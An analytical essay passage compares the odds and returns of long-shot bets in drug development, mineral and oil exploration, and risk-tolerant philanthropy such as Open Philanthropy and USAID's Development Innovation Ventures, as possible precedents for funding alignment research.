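Drug developers have a base rate of success drawn from thousands of past attempts, and it is still uncertain by a factor of two or three. Alignment projects have no completed cases to draw on, so any single percentage offered for one should come with a much wider range.

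### What an approved drug costs

Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the cost of a new drug in three ways, all in 2018 dollars:

| What the estimate includes | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
| Spending on the approved drug itself | $173 million |
| The above, plus spending on drugs that failed | $516 million |
| The above, plus the cost of tying up the money | $879 million |

One estimate of drug development costs accounts for failures by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. Preclinical work costs about $12 million per candidate and 8.5% of candidates win approval, so preclinical work costs about $139 million per approved drug.

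The last row reflects what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Sertkaya and colleagues used a rate of 11% a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval has to return about $2.84. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from the first human trial to approval at eight to ten years, and from idea to launch at 14. Development slowed in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), partly because the gaps between trials grew by three months.

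Costs would be much higher if developers couldn't stop early. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, taking one drug through all three phases and review costs about $120 million, including $89 million for Phase III. Since most drugs drop out before Phase III, the average drug entering Phase I costs only about $39 million. Venture capitalists get the same advantage from staged funding, but drug developers have the stages laid out for them.

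Large companies spend far more. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) estimates that the 20 companies with the largest research budgets spend an average of $2.67 billion to bring a drug from discovery to launch, including the cost of failures. That estimate starts from each company's whole research budget, including what it paid to acquire drugs from other firms, whereas Sertkaya and colleagues built up theirs from the cost per patient in trial contracts.

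### Whether the average drug pays

Deloitte also estimates the return on that spending. It forecasts sales of the drugs each company has in late-stage testing, adjusts for the chance of failure and compares the result with what the company has spent. For 2025 it estimated an average return of 7.0% a year, up from 1.2% in 2022. The median company's return was 4.0%.

By this measure, the average bet makes money but not enough to reward investors for the risk. Estimates of the return drug investors need range from 8.1% to 14.5% a year after inflation, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. If Deloitte's 7.0% includes inflation, the shortfall is even larger. But Deloitte's returns are forecasts, and they leave out the small companies that develop many new drugs. They also leave out the benefit to patients, which a charity or government would want to count.

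As in venture capital, a few projects account for most of the value. About 9% of the late-stage projects produce around 70% of the forecast peak sales. One class of obesity and diabetes drugs, which includes Ozempic, accounts for 38% of the expected income. Without that class, the average return drops to 2.9%.

Investors in small biotech companies have had big successes more often than investors in software, but the successes have been smaller. In *Fighting gravity*, the biotech investor Bruce Booth looked at more than 270 biotech companies formed between 1996 and 2003. About half lost money for their investors, but 12% to 15% returned more than five times the investment, at least twice the share that Kerr and colleagues found for startups in general. But most successful biotechs sold for $200 million to $500 million, and Booth saw little prospect of one growing the way Facebook had.

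Drug development is therefore a weaker example of a profitable long shot than people who cite it tend to assume. It does show that an industry can spend decades funding projects with a 7% to 14% chance of approval, while individual companies make a great deal of money.

### Choosing better candidates

Developers can improve their odds by being more selective about which drugs they test, and on whom. One method is to use biomarkers, measurable signs such as a gene mutation, to help identify the patients most likely to respond. Wong and colleagues found a 10.3% chance of approval for programmes that selected patients this way, against 5.5% for those that didn't. Companies may use biomarkers mainly where they already understand the disease well, so the selection itself may not explain the whole difference.

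Genetics can help researchers choose a drug's target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a target less active. If those people rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the target has a better chance of preventing or treating it. Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support were about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it.

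A company can also set stricter rules for which projects it keeps funding. AstraZeneca checks each project against a fixed list of criteria, and Chancellor credits these checks for the company's long run of approvals. Filipova and colleagues found that 78% of AstraZeneca's 102 candidates failed between 2012 and 2016, while nearly all other estimates of the failure rate since 2000 fall between 87% and 95%.

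The newest evidence comes from Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, which compared small companies' programmes that used AI, usually to design the molecule, with similar programmes that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, well above the rate for the others. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. The group was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole hadn't changed.

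*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for a similar pattern in earlier data. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body absorbs well. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether the theory of the disease is right. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* adds that most AI-designed drugs act on well-understood targets, so they may have been more likely to pass Phase I regardless of how they were designed.

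If 75% of programmes passed Phase I and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a large improvement, but more drugs would fail in Phase II, where trials cost more. The results also provide little evidence about the latest AI, because at the average pace in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, a drug finishing Phase II today entered preclinical testing nearly seven years ago.

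### Alzheimer's disease

In Alzheimer's research, a theory of disease has kept failing in trials. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer’s disease drug-development pipeline*, found 244 compounds in trials between 2002 and 2012, of which regulators approved one, memantine. Leaving out 14 compounds still in Phase III, they calculated a failure rate of 99.6%, which is probably too high because it counts compounds still in Phases I and II as failures. But memantine only eases symptoms, and none of the drugs meant to slow the disease had beaten a placebo on a trial's main measure.

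Most of those drugs relied on the same idea. In 1992 Hardy and Higgins proposed that Alzheimer's starts when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain, which suggested that removing it would slow the disease. About two-thirds of the trials of disease-slowing drugs between 2002 and 2012 targeted amyloid, though no such drug had yet worked in people. In 2016 and 2017, 84% of the drugs entering Phase III still targeted amyloid, according to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*.

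*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026) examined the 12 largest Alzheimer's trials that ended between 2010 and 2026. Eleven tested drugs that targeted amyloid, and the sponsors stopped ten of the 12 trials because the drug wasn't working or had no realistic prospect of working.

Two antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, won FDA approval in 2023 and 2024. *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* describes their benefits as limited because they slow the decline but don't stop it. Guth doubts that the difference is large enough to matter to patients.

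Advocates of persistence can argue that a funder who gave up on amyloid in 2015 would have missed both drugs. Guth thinks the field should have changed course much earlier. He blames companies that had already spent too much to stop, grant panels full of researchers who had built their careers on amyloid, and regulators willing to accept amyloid removal as a sign of success. He shows that rival theories had been published before each of the 12 trials began.

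However, Guth himself reports that drugs based on several of the rival theories have since failed too, including the class of drugs behind the obesity boom, so it's hard to say that the money would have achieved more elsewhere. He now puts his hope in treating people before they have symptoms, because the brain changes begin 15 to 25 years earlier. In 2025 researchers reported that an amyloid antibody that had failed in people with symptoms might delay dementia in people treated sooner. If so, the amyloid theory was partly right, and testing it properly will take even longer.

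Persisting can be reasonable, but only if the developer lowers its estimate of the odds after each failure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that amyloid is the right target and, if it is, that each drug has a 20% chance of working. The first drug then has a 10% chance. After ten failures, the chance that the target is right has dropped to just under 10%, and the eleventh drug has only about a 2% chance. A developer who still assumed 10% would be overestimating the odds fivefold. The eleventh drug may still be worth testing, because a $200 million trial of a drug that would earn $20 billion breaks even at a 1% chance of success.

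Drug companies eventually diversified, giving up much of their reliance on the amyloid theory. Over the whole decade from 2016 to 2025, amyloid drugs made up 45% of those entering Phase III, far below their share at the start. Pfizer left Alzheimer's research, but the industry as a whole continued it. At the start of 2025, 182 trials were testing 138 treatments, according to *Rethinking Alzheimer's Disease Therapy*.

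### Patents, insurers and regulators

A successful drug would earn much less if competitors could copy it immediately. Patents prevent this, usually for 20 years from filing, although the developer spends much of that time on trials. Until the patent runs out, the company can charge far more than the drug costs to make, and insurers and governments pay much of the bill. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%, but its arthritis drug Humira had nearly $200 billion in sales between 2002 and 2023.

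Approval alone doesn't secure that income. In the US, nearly two-thirds of prescriptions for newly launched drugs go unfilled in the first year, and insurance coverage stays limited for several years, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011. Only 49% made a list of the top 3,000 products at any point in the ten years after approval. Some of the others treat rare diseases and may be valuable to the few people who need them.

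Even investors with no training in pharmacology can therefore look up whether the regulator found that a drug works and what the drug is worth on the market. A funder of alignment research, however, has to rely on the judgement of researchers, who often disagree.

Even a regulator's decision can be controversial. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an earlier amyloid antibody, because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although the evidence that it helped patients was weak. Guth cites a count of Alzheimer's drugs tested since 2003 that lists 98 failures and two successes, one of which is aducanumab. *Targeting Amyloid-β Proteins as Potential Alzheimer’s Disease Therapeutics* records that its maker, Biogen, discontinued the drug in November 2024. It still counts as a success in any success rate based on approval.

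## Mineral exploration: very low odds and a real risk of ruin

Mineral explorers, like drug developers, work in stages and abandon most projects. But exploration has no agreed marker of success comparable to a regulator's approval of a drug. Published odds of success range from about one in three to one in a million, mostly because they measure different things.

### From a survey to a mine

A company first chooses a region with promising geology, acquires the right to explore part of it and collects existing maps and records. Its geologists then map the rocks, sample the soil and measure magnetism or gravity, looking for places where several signs of ore coincide. The company drills a few holes at the best of these places. If one hits rich enough rock, the company drills many more on a grid to work out how much ore there is, a stage called resource definition. The last stage is a feasibility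 study, which estimates what a mine would cost and earn.

Kreuzer, Etheridge and colleagues (2008), in *Linking Mineral Systems Models to Quantitative Risk Analysis and Decision-Making in Exploration*, analyse a real copper and gold prospect whose owner they don't name. The prospect, which nobody had drilled, lay midway between two large deposits, each 40 km away. Soil over about 800 by 600 metres held unusual amounts of copper, gold and molybdenum, and geophysical surveys suggested an oval body about 100 metres down.

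For ore to form there, hot fluid had to pick up metal from a source, carry it upwards, reach a trap in fractured rock and leave enough of the metal behind. The paper puts the chances of these four steps at 94%, 56%, 49% and 25%, which multiply to 6.45%. Two more hurdles follow:

| Stage | Cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| First four drill holes | $0.3 million | 6.45% |
| Resource definition | $4 million | 30% |
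| Feasibility study | $10 million | 85% |

The chance of getting through all three stages is 1.6%, and a deposit that did so would be worth $143 million on average. Paying for every stage in advance would cost $14.3 million for an expected payoff of $2.4 million. If the company stops at the first failure, the expected cost drops to about $750,000, because 94% of the time it spends only the first $300,000. Staged funding therefore turns an expected loss into an expected gain, as it did in the venture capital example.

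All of this depends on the 6.45%, which is a matter of judgement. Kreuzer and colleagues warn that geologists' estimates are often too optimistic, and that their own method can give probabilities that are too high. The method splits the four steps into seven factors, so someone who knew nothing about a random spot on Earth and gave each factor a 50% chance would get 0.8%. That is well above the chance of hitting ore at most early-stage projects, even those that skilled teams pick. The copper prospect has some margin for error, since drilling it would break even if the chance were only about 1%.

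### One in three or one in a million

Canadian Mining Journal's *Canadian research program seeks to transform our understanding of how orebodies form* gives much longer odds than 1.6%, putting the chance of a mineral discovery becoming a mine at around one in a million. That is plausible only if "discovery" includes every showing, meaning any spot where a prospector notices traces of metal. It can't be right for the deposits that companies announce as discoveries. The data company S&P Global (2025) lists 258 major copper discoveries, of which 96, or 37%, have entered production and another 17 have reached construction.

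Another common figure, one in a thousand, is easier to trace. Kreuzer and colleagues put the chance of finding a deposit that later becomes a mine at 0.03% to 0.5% for greenfield exploration (far from known deposits) and 1% to 5% for brownfield exploration (near them). They credit these ranges to earlier work by Kreuzer and don't say how many projects lie behind them. *(Un) Certain Exploration Facts From Figures* puts realistic odds between 100 to 1 and 500 to 1 against, but those are the odds of making a discovery, whether or not it becomes a mine, and they apparently apply to each target tested.

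The odds for a single drill hole look far better. S&P Global (2026) reports that 33% of the copper holes drilled in Argentina between January 2021 and July 2026 gave significant results. Many of those holes were presumably drilled at known deposits, and it takes much more than one good hole to establish a mine.

| What one counts | What counts as success | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield projects | A mine | 0.03–0.5% |
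| Targets tested | A discovery | 0.2–1% |
| Brownfield projects | A mine | 1–5% |
| Copper holes in Argentina | A significant result | 33% |
| Major copper discoveries | Production so far | 37% |

The lowest and highest rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A speculative research idea with no results yet is more like a greenfield project than a major discovery, so a defender of alignment research who wants a fair comparison should use the first row.

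*Australian junior exploration floats, 2001–06, and their implications for IPOs* (Kreuzer, Etheridge and Guj, 2007) followed 179 small explorers that listed on the Australian stock exchange. By October 2006, 6% were producing, but six of the producers had bought or joined existing mines and one had reopened an old mine. Only two had found and defined ore themselves, at or near places where ore was already known. The companies had 970 projects between them, so about one project in 500 had succeeded, though most still had years to run.

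### Why a few deposits hold most of the value

Richard Schodde, who runs MinEx Consulting, sorts discoveries into tiers by their likely value. The top tier consists of large, low-cost mines that can run for more than 20 years and are worth about $2 billion each. Schodde (2023), in *Exploration*, counted 737 discoveries worldwide between 2012 and 2021. As with venture returns, a few of them accounted for most of the value. The 19 discoveries in the top tier made up 3% of the count but about 45% of the total value. Adding the 47 in the second tier brings the share of value to 73%.

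The skew arises partly because the metal in a deposit is its tonnage multiplied by its grade, the percentage of the rock that is metal, and both vary enormously. A deposit with four times the usual tonnage and twice the usual grade holds eight times as much metal. Multiplying quantities like these tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are huge. Kreuzer and colleagues found that this distribution fitted three databases of deposit values. For 33 copper deposits of the type in their example, the average value was $248 million and the standard deviation was $603 million. In a lognormal distribution with those figures, the median deposit is worth about $94 million, and three-quarters of deposits are worth less than the average.

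*Mining Exploration Business Valuation Simulations with Global VMS Deposits Database* (Bell, 2025) models how this affects profits. Bell took a US Geological Survey list of deposits that formed around volcanic vents on the sea floor, and valued the copper in each at $10,000 a tonne. He assumed that each deposit cost $10.5 million to find and that an explorer could sell it for 5% of the value of its metal, so any deposit with less than $211 million of copper would lose money.

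Of the 833 deposits in his results, 388 lost money, but the average profit was $42 million and the best deposit made $729 million. Very high-grade deposits tended to be small and very large ones tended to be low-grade, which kept the extremes from being greater.

Bell also tested ignoring deposits by grade and by size. Ignoring those with less than 0.5% copper barely helped, since 319 of the remaining 728 still lost money. Ignoring those under 1.5 million tonnes worked much better, since only 57 of the remaining 465 lost money and the average profit nearly doubled to $81 million. But this assumes that an explorer can tell a deposit's size before paying to measure it.

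The larger problem is that Bell lists only deposits that somebody found. He acknowledges that this leaves out the uncertainty before a discovery. On his assumptions, the average deposit sells for five times what it cost to find. If a failed search cost as much as a successful one, explorers would lose money on average if fewer than one search in five succeeded.

### The risk of ruin

When the chance of success is small, an ordinary run of bad luck can use up all of an explorer's money before the first win, however good the bet is on average. Slichter (1960), in *The Need of a New Philosophy of Prospecting*, a lecture to mining engineers, called this the law of gambler's ruin. In his example, each venture has a one in ten chance of success, so ten in a row will all fail 35% of the time. With enough money for 100 ventures, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 3 in 100,000 (Slichter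 gave 5 in 100,000).

If each target has a chance *p* of success and the targets are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At odds of 1 in 100, it works out as follows:

| Targets drilled | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

If each target has a 1 in 100 chance of success, it takes about 300 targets to reach a 95% chance of at least one success, though people often assume that 100 will almost guarantee it. At 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. It takes even more if the targets tend to fail together, for instance because the same mistaken theory led geologists to all of them.

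Suppose a target costs $300,000 to drill, a find is worth $60 million, and 1 target in 100 yields a find. Each target then brings in $600,000 on average, twice what it costs. A firm with $30 million can drill 100 targets, but it has a 37% chance of finding nothing and losing everything. It needs $90 million to have a 95% chance of at least one find.

Few small explorers have anything like that. The typical company in the 2007 survey by Kreuzer and colleagues raised A$4 million when it listed, held five projects and spent 28% of its running costs on overheads. Most had enough cash for two more years at most. Even if each of five projects had a 1 in 100 chance, 95% of such companies would find nothing. A foundation that backed five alignment projects at the same odds would be just as likely to have no successes, though it wouldn't necessarily go bankrupt.

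Slichter's remedy was enough capital and the will to keep going. He doubted that many managers had the will, because almost any management would be under great pressure to stop during a long losing run. That pressure is sometimes reasonable, because after 100 failures managers can't be sure whether their method is useless or just rarely succeeds. A firm with a 1 in 100 chance of success per target will fail on 100 targets in a row 37% of the time.

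He also expected that even the strongest companies would eventually need joint ventures. If ten firms can each afford to explore ten targets, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, a firm working alone has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the firms share all 100 targets equally, that chance falls to 37%. Each firm then owns a tenth of whatever they find, so its average return stays the same.

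Brown (1969), in *Stochastic Exploration*, argued Slichter's point on behalf of small companies. If a thousand people each play one round of Russian roulette, a statistician can predict fairly well that about 833 will survive. Brown argued that this percentage is useless to a single player, who plays only once. He thought many small operators had put themselves out of business by copying the methods of large ones.

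He then imagined 100 mining claims, ten of which contain ore, and a technique that finds ore half the time. A large company that explores all 100 should find about five deposits, while a small one that explores ten at random will probably find one at most. Both companies find an average of one deposit for every 20 claims they pay to explore, so Brown was wrong to conclude that the large company's chance of discovery per unit of cost is at least 50 times higher. But the large company is almost certain to find something, while the small one has roughly a 60% chance of finding nothing.

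In their 2008 paper, Kreuzer and colleagues write that an explorer can respond to this by testing more projects, spending less on each one (especially on those that fail) and choosing better ones. In *Exploration industry faces gambler's ruin*, Belfield reports that Michael Etheridge, one of Kreuzer's co-authors, was concerned that discovery rates had declined for 15 to 20 years despite higher spending. Belfield blames companies for spending too much on too few targets.

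### What exploration returns

Schodde has divided the estimated value of what explorers found by what they spent. A ratio below 1 means that they destroyed value.

| Where companies explored | Value per dollar, 2002–11 | Value per dollar, 2012–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $1.96 | $1.19 |
| Africa | $2.33 | $1.19 |
| Canada | $0.90 | $0.78 |
| United States | $1.03 | $0.54 |
| China | $0.81 | $0.49 |
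| Latin America | $1.19 | $0.42 |
| World | $1.29 | $0.69 |

In the second decade, explorers spent $196 billion and found deposits worth about $135 billion. The average cost of a discovery rose from $65 million between 1975 and 2005 to $218 million between 2011 and 2020. Schodde concludes that exploration used to create value and now breaks even at best. Exploration may not have created value even in the good years. Kreuzer and colleagues cite three studies from between 1993 and 2006 which concluded that it at best broke even and more likely lost money.

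Companies did better in their home countries. In a separate calculation excluding bulk minerals such as iron ore and coal, Schodde found that Australian companies created $1.63 of value per dollar spent in Australia, while foreign companies there created $1.02. Canadian companies roughly broke even in Canada, at $0.98.

Small explorers seem to do better than large ones, but not well enough to be profitable. The Gold Report's *Juniors Do It Better than Seniors* gives Schodde's figures for Canada from 2005 to 2014. Small companies spent $14.6 billion and found deposits worth $12.1 billion, or 83 cents for each dollar spent. Large companies spent $12.5 billion and found deposits worth $7.9 billion, or 63 cents for each dollar.

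These are rough estimates. Schodde gives every deposit in a tier the same notional value, based on the metal prices that people expected in 2013. Prices have risen sharply since, with gold up 65% in 2025 alone. Deposits can also turn out to be larger than they first seemed. Almost all the newest additions to S&P Global's count of major gold discoveries were discovered decades ago and have only recently proved large enough to qualify (S&P Global, 2025). Both points suggest that the 69 cents is too low.

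Delay, by contrast, reduces the return. Schodde values a deposit at the moment when a company decides to build the mine, and many deposits never get that far. According to S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026), a deposit takes an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production. An investor who could earn 8% a year elsewhere would need $3.43 after 16 years for each dollar spent at the start. The new producers in the 2007 Australian survey took a median of only 28 months from listing to production, but most of them had started with someone else's mine.

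Discoveries have also become rarer. Schodde's later survey, *Mineral Deposit Exploration* (2025), puts the current rate at 70 to 90 significant deposits a year, down from a peak of 202 in 2009, at a cost of about $200 million each. It attributes part of the decline to the boom, because the extra money drove up the price of labour and drilling and crowded companies out of the best districts. S&P Global counted only six major gold discoveries since 2020, and none in 2023 or 2024.

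### How an industry can survive on losing bets

If small explorers lose money as a group, their continued funding doesn't show that the average bet is a good one, because people might keep funding them for several other reasons.

Shareholders can profit even if nobody finds a mine. Of 169 companies in the Australian survey, 57% were trading above their issue price in October 2006, and ten had gained 500% or more. Metal prices were booming at the time, and a new company's shares could rise nearly tenfold before it had drilled a hole. Some investors hope to sell to a more excited buyer, and others may enjoy having a small chance of a huge gain. The same enjoyment has kept lotteries going for centuries, even though the average ticket loses money.

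Small explorers depend on this appetite. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Exploration and the Listed Resource Sector* (2012) reports that they raise money almost entirely by selling shares, and had little trouble doing so while commodity prices were rising. When the boom ended, new listings fell from 38 in 2012 to eight in 2014, according to MinEx Consulting's *Survival rates and financial performance of Australian junior explorers* (2015). But only 33 companies left the exchange that year, and about 650 remained.

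Governments also help. Australia gives tax credits to people who buy new shares in small explorers. A study commissioned by AMEC, an industry association that lobbies for the scheme, estimated that each dollar of credits brought an extra $6.38 of investment into the industry, of which $2.41 went into exploration. Such support can let a shareholder profit from a project that would otherwise lose money.

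The people who choose the projects may be too hopeful, and they don't bear most of the cost. In the Australian survey, outside investors put up the A$4 million and typically received about half of the company. The rest went to its promoters, early backers and the sellers of its projects. Critics complained of "lifestyle companies" that spent the money on fancy offices and directors' salaries.

A company with unusually good geologists or access to a rich district can still reasonably expect to make money from exploration, even though the industry loses money on average. Schodde's figures for Australian companies exploring at home suggest that some do. Low odds alone also don't make a bet unwise, since other industries have profited from long shots. But anyone who cites mineral explorers as proof that such bets are sensible needs to specify which explorers, where and in which decade.

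Mining companies have meanwhile been moving money from long shots towards bets that pay off sooner, as venture capital investors have. According to S&P Global, grassroots exploration, the search for entirely new deposits, fell from 49% of exploration budgets in the late 1990s to a record low of 21% in 2025. Exploration around existing mines took 45%.

### Oil and gas: checking the odds

Oil companies have made the same mistake. Shell, Mobil and Amoco each reported that their exploration in little-known areas from the late 1970s to the early 1990s had destroyed value, according to AAPG Explorer's *myth of the prospector lingers*. The article attributes this to the romantic idea of the prospector and the salesmanship that went with it. From the late 1980s, companies began to estimate each prospect's chance of success more systematically, which Kreuzer and colleagues say improved results.

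In *Prospect risk, pot odds, and efficient drill or no-drill decision making* (2016), the petroleum geologist Frank Peel recommends borrowing a rule from poker. The chance of success needed to break even is *c* / (*r* + *c*), where *c* is the cost of a dry well and *r* is the net reward of a successful one. This is the same break-even probability as before, because the net reward plus the cost equals the full payoff. If a dry well costs $100 million and a successful one nets $250 million, the company needs a 29% chance of success (100/350) to break even and a 36% chance to earn a 25% return.

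Peel argues that geologists needn't agree on an exact chance of success. If they think it is 40% and further study might move that to 35% or 45%, the estimate stays above 29% either way and the company can go ahead. More study is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. Suppose a prospect has an estimated 30% chance of success and breaks even at 20%. A good result from a fluid sample taken at a nearby well would raise the estimate to 35%, and a bad one would lower it to 15%, which is too low to justify drilling. For these to average 30%, there must be a 25% chance that the result is bad and the sample changes the decision.

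Peel and Brooks show in *What to expect when you are prospecting* that new information can raise or lower the estimate of a prospect's odds, but the expected change is zero. People often assume instead that more research will improve the odds. If a team's estimates usually rise as it does more work, it was too pessimistic at the start or has become too optimistic since.

Peel gives evidence that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. In his experience of hundreds of prospects, an initial estimate of 25% might typically move to 20% or 30% with further work, and different teams usually agree to within about the same range. But all the teams could be too optimistic, and he doesn't compare predicted with actual success rates. He also points out that drilling one well can't show whether an estimate was accurate, because a dry hole is compatible with any estimate below 100%.

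A company that drills many wells can check its own estimates. If it gives 50 prospects a 20% chance each, about ten should succeed. If only five do, the estimates were probably too high, because accurate estimates would lead to five or fewer successes only about 5% of the time. A mineral explorer with 50 prospects at 1 in 1,000 can't learn much this way. It has a 95% chance of finding nothing if the estimate is right, and a 97.5% chance if the true odds are half as good.

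## Philanthropy that copied the venture capital model

Some charitable foundations have copied the venture capital model, even though they usually can't recognise a success by what somebody will pay for it, as venture capitalists, drug developers and mineral explorers can. This makes them a closer precedent for alignment research, whose results also have no market price.

### The case for hits-based giving

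Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in 2016 on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker where he and Cari Tuna then had to approve every grant. He was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. He suspected that the best philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

Karnofsky asked readers to compare two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising because both prevent 500 deaths on average. The example gives no reason to prefer risky grants, but he offered three other arguments for thinking that the best grants will often be risky.

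The first argument was historical: a few philanthropists had changed the world by backing ideas with no clear prospect of success. The second was that philanthropists needn't make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can support early, unpopular or very slow work that governments and investors avoid. The third, the analogy with venture capital, is the weakest, because a few big winners don't guarantee a good average, and the typical venture fund has probably done worse than a stock index.

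Karnofsky then rejected several rules that most funders would consider prudent. He wouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts, avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because such rules might have excluded the biggest successes of the past. He admitted that an ideal grant of this kind would look to outsiders like a bad decision made by an insular group on little evidence, and that it might be one. His safeguards were to study each field closely, consider the worst plausible outcome and find out why other funders hadn't funded it. An outsider can't easily check whether a grantmaker has done any of this well.

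Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *Hits-Based Giving* repeats the example of the two $1 million grants and the three arguments, but is more cautious. Coefficient Giving suspects its estimates are more often too high than too low, and accepts that this can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. If the 10% chance in Karnofsky's example were really 5%, the risky grant would prevent only 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one. The grantmaker also now expects many of its grants to perform about as planned, and won't fund a project unless it knows what success would look like.

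### The Green Revolution and the pill

The historical argument relies heavily on two examples. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying for research in Mexico to raise crop yields. This work led to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America. Karnofsky quotes Wikipedia, which credits the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick, a wealthy feminist, paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

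Both projects began with some evidence that they could work. Plant breeders already knew how to develop crops with higher yields and more resistance to disease, and hybrid maize had transformed farming in the United States. It was less clear whether farmers in poor countries would benefit. For the pill, biologists had shown in 1937 that the hormone progesterone stopped rabbits from ovulating. By the time McCormick began funding the biologist Gregory Pincus in 1953, chemists at two drug companies had recently made versions of the hormone that worked by mouth. US regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. Much of the risk in funding it was political, and Karnofsky himself thinks that controversy over contraception had kept other funders away.

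He gives no costs for either project. McCormick's contribution is usually put at about $2 million, a small sum for a technology that hundreds of millions of women have used. For the Green Revolution, at the rate in Karnofsky's example of 500 deaths prevented per $1 million, saving a billion lives would cost roughly $2 trillion. Governments, other foundations and millions of farmers also deserve credit, but even if the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of it, its share would be worth about $20 billion of ordinary grants, which could make up for many failed projects.

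That calculation supports Karnofsky's claim that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would do very well overall. But a funder can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect. Judging a method only by examples chosen because they succeeded is a mistake known as survivorship bias.

Karnofsky accepts in a footnote that this is possible. He replies that his examples don't come from a huge pool, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This helps a little, but he chose the issues with hindsight as well as the donors. If 100 issues each had ten prominent donors, the lists would contain 1,000 names, and each donor might have funded dozens of projects.

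A better history would start from everything foundations funded, but many large foundations have no public digital records of their grants before 2000. Open Philanthropy reviewed a casebook of 100 of the highest-achieving foundation projects since 1900, which can't be used to estimate a success rate because it leaves out the failures. It also commissioned studies of how donors had tried to build young fields, including cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which are still small, and the conservative legal movement, which has been far more successful.

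### An aid fund that measured its whole portfolio

The best evidence comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched in 2010 to fund new ways of helping poor people. Companies, charities and academics could apply for up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test and up to $15 million to expand something that worked. USAID (2022) counted 11,762 applications and 252 awards, a success rate of about 2%.

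*Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023) presents an evaluation of DIV's first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. Michael Kremer, an economist who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize, carried it out with Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas. They couldn't measure the benefits of every project, so they added up the benefits of a few large successes and compared them with the cost of the whole portfolio. If those benefits exceeded the total cost, the portfolio had paid off even if every other project achieved nothing.

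Nine of the 41 innovations reached more than a million people, and five of those nine had good enough data to put a dollar value on their effects. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, the five were:

- affordable reading glasses
- road safety stickers for minibuses
- water treatment dispensers
- software for community health workers
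- digital monitoring of staff attendance

The calculation for the glasses shows how the method works. A trial had found that tea pickers became 22% more productive when they had glasses, and Kremer's team cautiously assumed half that gain. Distributors had supplied 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries. DIV had provided 5% of the investment in developing the idea, so the team credited it with 5% of the benefit. DIV's share came to $31.8 million, and it had spent $430,000.

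By 2019 the five innovations had produced $281 million in benefits on this basis. The whole portfolio had cost $16 million, including administration, so DIV returned at least $17 for each dollar spent. The glasses and the stickers together accounted for about $34 million of the benefits, and the other three innovations for nearly $247 million.

| Type of award | Number of awards | Total awarded | People reached | Share of awards that reached over a million |
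|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 | $2.4 million | 19.9 million | 17% |
| Test | 18 | $9.6 million | 77.3 million | 25% |
| Expansion | 1 | $7.4 million | 2.2 million | 100% |

The earliest grants, for pilots, reached about eight people per dollar, as did the later grants for tests. The one expansion award, for water dispensers, cost more than three dollars per person. But clean water saves lives more often than a sticker in a minibus does, so the number of people reached is a poor guide to the benefit. The Stanford Social Innovation Review also notes that the evaluators called the million-person threshold arbitrary and chose it because detailed data were expensive to collect.

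There are reasons to be cautious about the 17-to-1 ratio. Kremer co-founded DIV, was its scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations, though he disclosed these ties or they are on public record. His team's first estimate was 5 to 1, and by 2026 the figure for DIV had risen to about 40 to 1, so the ratio is sensitive to the data and assumptions. Most importantly, dividing the credit according to who paid doesn't show what would have happened without DIV, because other funders might have stepped in.

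Even so, if only 6% of the benefits credited to DIV had depended on its money, the portfolio would still have broken even. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) uses the same method, comparing the benefits of the fund's fastest-maturing innovations with the cost of its whole portfolio.

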